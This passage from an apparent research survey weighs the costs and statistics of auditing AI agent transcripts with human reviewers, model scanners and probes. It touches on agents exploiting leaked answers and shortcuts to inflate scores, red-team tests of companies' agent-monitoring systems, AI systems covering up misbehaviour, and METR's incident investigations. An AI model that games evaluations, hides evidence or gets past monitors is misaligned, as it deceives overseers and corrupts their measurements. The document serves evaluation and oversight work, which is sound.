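Most of these accuracy figures treat human labels as the truth, so errors in the labels distort the figures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, and that human reviewers catch 80% of the faulty transcripts but also wrongly mark 2% of the sound ones. They would label 59 transcripts as faulty, 40 correctly and 19 wrongly. A perfect scanner would flag all 50 faulty transcripts but match only 40 of the 59 human labels, for a measured sensitivity of about 0.68. Its other ten flags would be counted as false positives, although they are correct. A measured sensitivity of about 0.70 therefore doesn't by itself show that a scanner misses three faults in ten.

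The measured figures can also be too high, if people and scanners overlook the same well-hidden faults or if people adopt the scanner's mistakes. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human labels probably miss some faults and include some judgements on which their reviewers reasonably disagreed. Raj and colleagues suspect that label noise and overlapping categories lower the scores on their benchmarks.

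Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent broke into an application with a secret key that it apparently remembered from training, since the key is public in the application's source code. The human reviewer and both scanners scored this as a potential leak. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test finding such keys or only using them. The benchmark's designers have to decide that, because a closer reading of the transcript can't settle it.

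The benchmarks also use different rules for identifying causes. If an agent misreads a refund policy and much later pays the wrong amount, ReplayRCA gives credit for replacing the payment. Under Who&When's rule, the cause is the misreading, the earliest decisive error, so a model that names the payment is right on ReplayRCA and wrong on Who&When. TRAIL would list both errors.

Another approach is to have experts rate the diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. In *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote reports on 150 failed runs. Six experts and a model judge scored the reports out of 100, and the experts didn't know which system had written which report. The experts' scores averaged 66 and the model's 85. The largest gap was for a report that the experts gave 40.0 and the model 80.7. The experts and the model mostly ranked the systems in the same order, so the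 model may be good enough for choosing between systems, but its scores are weak evidence of whether a report is good. Nobody had established the true causes, so even the experts' scores measure only how convincing and useful they found a report.

Faults with known causes are also an imperfect test of reviewers, because a fault in the environment may never appear in the transcript. When Mohl and colleagues planted complete solutions in some development tasks, agents often ignored them and did the work honestly, sometimes failing. No reviewer could have detected those leaks from the agents' behaviour. When the team instructed agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always flagged the leak, but such cases are much less realistic.

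Planted faults can measure how many known problems a reviewer misses, while expert labels cover problems that occur naturally, including ones nobody would have thought to plant. When expert labels name a cause, researchers could restart a sample of the failed runs from the labelled step with the expert's correction applied, and count how often the agent then succeeds. Publishing the answer each expert gave before any discussion would also show how much of a model's apparent error is disagreement among the experts.

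## What each method costs and why the cost grows with tasks and models

Each method uses different resources. Logging needs storage and secure access, human audits take expert hours, scanners use tokens and the time of the people who validate them, and probes need repeated runs. Experts also need time to label failures, and restarting the failed runs to test those labels uses model budget. The published figures in the table come from only a few projects, and most are bills for model usage, so this section's estimates of staff time depend on assumptions.

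| Work | Published time or price |
| --- | --- |
| HAL's 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |
| BenchGuard's audit of 50 tasks | Under $15 and less than 12 minutes |
| One agent publishing an iPhone app | About $1,000 |
| One agent attempting a research question | Six days, with a model budget of $3,000 |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Three investigators, six days on site, about $400,000 in model usage |
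| METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring | One person for three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's agent monitoring | Two people for three weeks |

The last two rows come from METR's list of its publications. In both projects, researchers looked for ways to get past the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, so the work only partly resembles a transcript audit.

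### Storing transcripts and saved states

Text is cheap to store. At four characters per token, HAL's 2.5 billion tokens take up about 10 gigabytes, which costs 20 cents a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. Restart experiments need saved states, which are much larger. If each state takes up one gigabyte and the evaluator saves 20 per run, the states from HAL's runs would take up about 435,000 gigabytes and cost about $8,700 a month to store.

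Evaluators also have to protect what they store. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In October it argued that tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

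Gaps in the record also make investigations take longer. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back for two more days to run further experiments and clarify how it had assembled the datasets. Because the team had pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and the team made a third two-day visit.

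### How many clean transcripts are enough

An auditor who reads a random sample of transcripts and finds no faults can't conclude that there are none, but can rule out a high fault rate. Suppose that a share p of all transcripts is faulty and that the reviewer has sensitivity s. Each transcript then has a probability s·p of containing a fault that the reviewer catches. The probability that n independent transcripts all look clean is (1 − s·p)ⁿ. To rule out a fault rate of p or higher at 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

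n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s·p)

With p at 5% and s at 0.8, the product s·p is 0.04, and n is −2.996 / −0.0408, or 74 after rounding up.

| Fault rate to rule out | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

For small values, n is close to 3/(s·p), so halving either the fault rate or the sensitivity roughly doubles the reading. Mohl and colleagues arrive at about 75 transcripts for human reviewers and 120 for scanners, using the same 5% threshold and the same two sensitivities. (They also give 199 transcripts for a threshold of 2.5% and a sensitivity of 0.5. The formula gives 239 for that case, and 199 for a threshold of 3%.)

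In tests by Mohl and colleagues, five of the eight combinations of scanner model and fault type had a sensitivity below 0.5, the value they call a conservative assumption for scanners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated sensitivity of 0.17 for tool failures. At that level, an auditor would need 351 clean transcripts, compared with 119 at a sensitivity of 0.5.

The formula assumes that people check every apparent fault and discard the false alarms. Without that check, an evaluator could never rule out a fault rate below the scanner's false alarm rate, however many transcripts it scanned. The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but τ-Bench Airline has only 50 tasks, so 74 transcripts from one model must include repeated attempts at some tasks.

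After confirming a fault, the auditor has to read more transcripts to find out how common it is. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reading about 200 transcripts would be enough to estimate a fault rate of up to 10% to within five percentage points. At a rate of 40%, the margin would be about eight points.

### Ten benchmarks and ten models

These numbers are for one model on one benchmark. Ten models and ten benchmarks make 100 combinations, so an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.8 needs 7,400 transcripts. At an assumed half hour each, reading them takes 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If a second person independently labeled every transcript, that would double the hours.

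The auditor can save most of this time if the faults are the same for every model. A missing software package, for example, will hinder any agent that needs it. For such faults, 74 transcripts per benchmark would be enough, from any mix of models, and the total would fall to 370 hours. Cheating can vary by model, because one model may exploit a leaked answer that another ignores. Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners flagged more transcripts when the agent tried to get around the task than when it worked in good faith. They suggest running agents that deliberately look for exploits, which could reveal a benchmark's weaknesses without a separate audit for each model. The auditor would still have to read ordinary transcripts to learn how often each model exploits those weaknesses.

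The number of transcripts can also grow faster than the number of combinations. Each audit has up to a 5% chance of passing a combination with a 5% fault rate, so if all 100 combinations had that fault rate, about five would pass. An auditor who wants to be 95% confident that none of the 100 has a fault rate that high can lower each audit's chance of this error to 0.05%. That raises the sample from 74 to 187 transcripts per combination, and the total to 9,350 hours.

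Half an hour per transcript is also optimistic. HAL's runs average about 115,000 tokens each, 2.5 billion in total. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a transcript of average length takes almost six hours to read in full, so a reviewer would get through less than a tenth of it in half an hour. Reading 7,400 transcripts of that length would take about 42,500 hours. The true figure may be lower, because logs of model calls often repeat earlier parts of the conversation, which a reviewer can skip.

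Long research runs are far beyond this. Pilditch and colleagues report that the research run they analysed with Transect generated almost 13 million tokens. By the same assumptions:

13,000,000 × 0.75 = 9,750,000 words
9,750,000 / 250 = 39,000 minutes = 650 hours

That is about 16 weeks of full-time reading for a single run. A careful reviewer might need more time, because code and tables take longer to read than prose and connecting events that are far apart requires rereading, while a reviewer who skimmed routine output would need less. The main agent launched helper agents 79 times, and the helpers produced 89% of the tokens. Reading only the main agent's share would take about 72 hours, but the reviewer would have to trust the main agent's account of what the helpers did.

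Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. If all of that were new text, one person would need 5,000 to 50,000 hours to read it.

### Tokens and validation hours for scanners

A scanner can read the same material cheaply. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, one pass over an average HAL transcript costs about 35 cents. GPT-5.4's scanner for ground truth access had a sensitivity of 0.70, so it would need to read 85 transcripts per combination. Reading 8,500 transcripts for all 100 combinations would cost about $2,900 in model usage.

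People then have to check the flags. The scanner's specificity was 0.84, so even if every transcript were sound, it would flag about 1,360 of them. Checking these at half an hour each would take 680 hours, less than a fifth of the 3,700 hours for the human audit. If the scanner cites the relevant message and a reviewer can settle each flag in ten minutes, this falls to about 230 hours.

These savings depend on knowing the scanner's sensitivity, which takes many hours to measure. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed faults are enough to measure a true sensitivity of 0.85 to within 8.5 percentage points. If a tenth of transcripts are faulty, finding 100 faults by random sampling means screening about 1,000 transcripts, which takes 500 hours at half an hour each, or 1,000 hours if the fault rate is 5%. Choosing transcripts that a scanner has flagged reduces the work, but they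 used this method and still fell short of 100 faults for every type.

Validating the scanner once takes 500 hours and checking takes another 680, which together is much less labour than the human audit. But if the scanner needs a separate validation on each of the ten benchmarks, validation alone takes 5,000 hours, and the human audit takes less labour overall. Whether scanners save labour on a broad evaluation therefore depends largely on how well a validation on one benchmark carries over to the next.

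An open-ended investigation also uses far more tokens than a scan with a fixed rubric. METR spent about $400,000 in credits on an investigation of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, nearly 900 times the cost of the simple scan. This overstates the cost of reading, because the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the gap probably comes from the length of the transcripts, often many millions of tokens, and from analyst agents repeatedly rereading the same material to answer different questions.

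Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis costs far less than running additional evaluations. This is plausible for scanners, since 35 cents is well below HAL's average of $1.84 per run. But if a human reviewer costs $50 an hour, half an hour of reading costs as much as 13 more HAL runs. Even several hours of reading cost less than one repetition of a test like the iPhone app, which costs $1,000 a run.

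### Repeated runs for probes

A probe's cost depends mostly on the price of a run. Suppose a probe compares the original setup with four separate changes, such as a reworded instruction or an added tool. With 94 runs in each of the five conditions, enough to detect a rise in success from 30% to 50%, the probe takes 470 runs. Those runs cost about $865 at HAL's average price and $470,000 at $1,000 a run.

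Testing four changes also makes a false alarm more likely. A standard correction divides the 5% limit on false alarms by four, which raises the requirement to about 134 runs per condition. The probe then costs about $1,230 at the lower price and $670,000 at the higher one. HAL's average includes both cheap and expensive models, so probing an expensive one costs more.

| Scope, with 94 runs per condition | Runs | At $1.84 a run | At $1,000 a run |
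| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model on one benchmark | 470 | $865 | $470,000 |
| Ten models on one benchmark | 4,700 | $8,650 | $4.7 million |
| Ten models on ten benchmarks | 47,000 | $86,500 | $47 million |

The table leaves out the work of designing each change, building controls and checking that restored runs match the originals. A team can reuse some of this work between models but much less between benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own environment and likely causes of failure.

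As tasks become longer, evaluators can afford fewer repetitions, even though each run gives the agent more opportunities to diverge. Pilditch and colleagues add that an agent's performance may depend heavily on its token budget. Shortening runs to save money can therefore change the behaviour the probe is meant to explain.

### Limits that a larger budget doesn't remove

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (October 2026) collects reactions to Anthropic's decision to admit six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company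 Suzu Labs commented that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company works in the same business, but the reading time alone supports his point. At 250 words a minute, six people reading full time would need almost three weeks to read one 13-million-token run.

Rubrics can also fail when evaluators apply them to new material. Mohl and colleagues tried their scanners on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that don't require an agent. The question files had a different format, and the scanner sometimes treated its own instructions as part of the question. The fix was easy, but someone first had to notice the problem by reading the output closely, since running more scans with the same faulty rubric would only have produced more wrong labels.

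By the estimate above, each new model adds 370 hours of auditing across ten benchmarks. If developers release one important model a month, the audits need more than two full-time readers, not counting the time to run probes or update scanners. Adding staff can't make up for a deadline of a few days, because people need time to learn a benchmark and agree on a rubric. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that reviewer time can't keep growing in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of releases.

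A past audit can also become outdated even if the benchmark doesn't change. CORE-Bench used confidence intervals to decide which numerical answers to accept. Kirgis and colleagues report that these intervals were too strict and caused Claude Opus 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 17%. This kind of fault has little effect while agents rarely get the right result, because wrong answers would fail anyway.

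Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of all correct answers. An agent that gets 10% of the tasks right loses two percentage points from its score, while one that gets 90% right loses 18. An auditor who notices the fault in 80% of the transcripts that contain it would have about a 30% chance of missing it entirely after reading 74 of the weaker agent's transcripts, but would almost certainly find it in 74 of the stronger agent's. Reading more of the weaker agent's transcripts would improve the odds, but the auditor would still have reason to dismiss the fault because it lowers that agent's score by only two points.

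### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

The most expensive investigations try to trace a model's misbehaviour to how its developer trained it. In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addresses it.

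METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. It had documented 44 incidents at the major developers by May 2026. At a month each, fully investigating all of them would take one team almost four years, so it makes sense to reserve full investigations for the worst cases.

Investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and have access to either complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct them. They would also run classifiers over the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred in it. For an even more thorough investigation, METR recommends ablation tests, in which investigators remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. An ablation is a narrow probe, and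 each condition requires at least partly retraining a model, so outsiders can't do it without the developer's data and computing power.

Companies decide how much of this access to grant. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports on an arrangement that OpenAI announced in November with four research organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR's October proposal, which would ideally have given outside researchers access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve in advance which models and documents Transluce can use and which researchers it can speak to. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, compared with six days for METR's team in the summer, but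 OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

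## Should a fixed budget buy more runs, more reading or more probes?

An evaluator who pays people to read transcripts has less money left for runs. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues argue that the reading is worth the money because closely reading a few transcripts is more informative than running the agent again. They also describe the opposing view, that a fixed budget may be better spent on more samples or tasks.

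There is good evidence that evaluators run agents too few times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 transcripts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make output repeatable, didn't remove the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is typical of these data, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine full runs of each, and a one-point difference takes about 36.

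Many published improvements are about this small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collects the margins reported in nine papers on methods that automatically improve agents. Confirming the median margin of 3.4 points would take 23 independent runs per method on Terminal-Bench, and confirming a 1.2-point margin would take 181. Significance tests don't help if each system has only one score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that compared single scores from identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

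Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Bjarnason and colleagues test the trade directly by spending the same budget both ways. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, has some evidence for each side. Detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling two agents apart took roughly 39 to 113. Yet a few runs were enough to expose a cache that worked for an agent with one model and failed with another. The agents' gains also shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on, a drop that more runs on the original year would not have revealed.

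### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that comes from chance, and it shrinks as runs are added. Bias is a systematic error that stays the same however many runs there are. The typical total error is

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose an agent passes 168 of 400 independent runs, or 42%, but 48 of the passes came from shortcuts. Its success rate without shortcuts is 30%, so the score is 12 points too high. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 400), or about 2.5 points. Doubling the runs cuts the standard error to 1.7 points, but the root-mean-square error, which also includes the bias, only falls from 12.3 to 12.1. The 95% interval narrows from about 37–47% to 39–45%, which moves its lower end further from the true 30%.

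Now suppose that someone instead reads 75 of the 168 passing transcripts, chosen at random, and finds 21 shortcuts. The other 54 are 72% of the sample, so the corrected success rate is 0.42 × 0.72, or about 30%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from the reading and from the runs:

√(0.42² × 0.72 × 0.28 / 75 + 0.72² × 0.42 × 0.58 / 400) = 0.028

That is 2.8 points, slightly more than the original standard error, but the bias is gone if the reader catches every shortcut. A reader who catches 80% leaves a bias of 2.4 points.

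If runs are cheap, the money spent on reading could more than double the number of runs. At half an hour per transcript and $50 an hour, the reading costs $1,875, which would buy about 1,000 more runs at HAL's average price. With 1,400 runs, the standard error is 1.3 points, but the bias is still 12 points. In this example, reading would be better than even an unlimited number of free runs if shortcuts added more than about 2.6 points to the score. If they added less, the extra runs could be better.

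Real benchmarks fall on both sides of that threshold. In CAISI's search, successful cheating added about 0.3 points to scores on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8 points on its version of CVE-Bench. CAISI could distinguish the two cases only because it had examined the transcripts. An evaluator can therefore start by reading a small sample. In the example, finding no shortcuts in about 47 randomly chosen passing transcripts would rule out a bias above 2.6 points at 95% confidence. The rest of the budget could then go to runs.

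Bias matters less when comparing two agents if it affects both equally, because it cancels out of the difference between their scores. A wrong answer key that lowers every agent's score by two points doesn't change their ranking. The effect of shortcuts often doesn't cancel out, because some models take them much more often than others. An evaluator who suspects broken tasks has to sample failing transcripts as well as passing ones, because honest work that the grader rejected appears only among the failures.

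### Scan everything and read a sample

Two-stage review makes better use of the reading hours. A scanner checks every transcript, and people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. Mohl and colleagues used this design to test their scanners. Each sampled transcript gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so one with a 1-in-16 chance represents 16 transcripts.

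Here is an invented example with 1,000 transcripts:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Transcripts that people read | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1/4 | 1/16 | |
| Weight | 4 | 16 | |
| Faults found | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Estimated faults (faults found × weight) | 120 | 32 | 152 |

The estimated fault rate is 15.2%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. A simple random sample would need about 176 transcripts to be this precise. Without the weights, the evaluator would report a rate of 32%, because the sample heavily overrepresents flagged transcripts.

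Skipping the unflagged sample would lower the estimate to 12% and make the scanner appear to miss nothing, although its estimated sensitivity is 79% (120/152). Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where finding one more fault would raise the estimate by 1.6 points. Even if people had found no faults in those 50 transcripts, the 800 could still contain about 46 faults.

Real scanners do miss some faults. Mohl and colleagues had people label 298 development transcripts for leaked answers without seeing the output of two scanner models. The people found 32 faults, of which both models flagged 12, only one model flagged eight, and both missed 12. The models disagreed on 32 transcripts, and a quarter of these were faulty, so disagreements are a good place to read more closely. But someone who read only the transcripts flagged by at least one model would have missed the 12 faults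 among the 250 that neither flagged, which is more than a third of the total.

### Combining many model labels with few human ones

Statisticians have other ways to combine cheap labels with expensive ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare two families of methods. One is the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula used earlier to adjust a flag rate for the scanner's sensitivity and specificity. The other is prediction-powered inference, which measures the scanner's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts it:

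corrected rate = scanner's rate − average of (scanner's label − human label)

Suppose a scanner flags 18.7% of all transcripts as faulty. In a random sample of 100, it flags 19, while people find faults in five. The scanner overstates the sample's fault rate by 14 percentage points, so subtracting 14 from 18.7 gives a corrected estimate of 4.7% for all transcripts.

Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. A tuned version gives the scanner's labels less weight when they are less informative. The table applies their variance formulas to 1,000 scanned transcripts and 100 human labels. For comparison, it includes a two-stage review of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts. The first case uses the accuracy of GPT-5.4's scanner for leaked answers, and the second uses the accuracy of a better, hypothetical scanner. The normal approximation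 is rough in the first case because 100 random transcripts would contain only about five faults.

| Method | Standard error: 5% faulty, sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.84 | Standard error: 30% faulty, both 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random human labels alone | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Tuned version, with the best weight | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |
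| Two-stage review | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

Every method of using the scanner's labels improves greatly on human labels alone when the fault is common and the scanner is good. If the fault is rare and the scanner is mediocre, two of the corrections do worse than human labels alone, and the tuned version does barely better.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label. For yes-or-no labels, the best share of transcripts to give to people is

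share = √( (cost of a scan / cost of a human label) × d / (V − d) )

Here d is the share of transcripts on which the scanner and a person would disagree. V is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share that people would label faulty. In the table's second case, d is 0.05 and V is 0.21. If a scan costs 35 cents and a human label costs $25, people should read about 6.6% of the transcripts. In the first case, d is 0.167 and V is 0.0475. When d is that large, the best policy of this kind is to have people label everything in the sample and leave the scanner's labels out of the estimate.

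Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that people should read more of the transcripts on which the scanner is likely to be wrong. Every transcript must have some chance of human review, because the estimate divides by that chance. The evaluator doesn't know the scanner's error rates in advance, so they have to be estimated from a small pilot.

These methods estimate how human readers would label the transcripts, so they preserve any bias in the human labels. The formulas of Chen and colleagues also assume that people label a random sample, so an evaluator who has people check only the flags can't use them.

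More human labels don't help if they measure the wrong thing. *The RAT* (2026) tests this on systems that retrieve documents before answering. Labels on task success reduced the error in the estimated task success rate, but extra labels on whether retrieval had worked left it nearly unchanged. By the same logic, an evaluator who wants to know how much shortcuts inflate a score should pay for labels on passing runs before labelling every tool error.

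### When a probe is worth its runs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how common a behaviour is in passed and failed runs, a simple calculation that should come before any probe. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed runs, it can't have inflated the score much, so an evaluator concerned only with the score doesn't need to find its cause.

A probe is worth considering when rival explanations of a failure would lead to different decisions. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex timed out on Terminal-Bench, and rerunning it with a longer time limit could change a developer's choice of model. The developer could extend the limit and keep the model if it only needed more time, but might go back to its predecessor if it was stuck and would have failed anyway. By contrast, someone who only wants InterCode to work doesn't need to know which repair helped.

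The possible loss also limits how much it makes sense to pay for a probe. Suppose that choosing the wrong fix would waste $20,000, and that without a probe the developer has a 40% chance of choosing it. A perfect probe would save $8,000 on average. A probe with 188 runs costs about $350 at HAL's average price, far less than it could save. At $1,000 a run, it would cost $188,000, and the developer would do better to try the likelier fix.

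### A benchmark author, a developer and a safety evaluator

A benchmark author should spend most of the budget on reading transcripts. Finding as many faults as possible to repair matters more than measuring their rate precisely, so it makes sense to deliberately pick transcripts that are likely to reveal faults. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. Transcripts from several models are more useful than many from one, since different agents find different shortcuts.

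A developer comparing two versions of an agent often cares about differences of a few points, which take many runs to detect. Reading transcripts of a few dozen successful runs from each version first would show whether shortcuts raise one version's score more than the other's. Developers also have the most use for probes, because they can change the prompt, the tools or the model once they know the cause.

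A safety evaluator looking for rare events needs many runs as well as reading. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 400 on average, there is a 37% chance that 400 runs won't contain a single case. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the evaluator needs about 1,200 runs with perfect detection, or about 1,700 with a scanner that catches 70% of cases. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an event such as a deleted database is easy to confirm, so the scanner should miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. One confirmed case may be enough to act on. Dubois and colleagues distinguish this kind of flagging from research, which needs statistical analysis.

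Two-stage weighting works poorly for events this rare. A sample of 50 unflagged transcripts will almost never contain one, and if it does, that single case will stand for many transcripts and dominate the estimate. Testing the scanner on known or planted cases and having people read every flagged transcript is more practical. The evaluator can also use a probe to make the event more common, for example by giving the agent impossible tasks, though the resulting rate applies only to those conditions.
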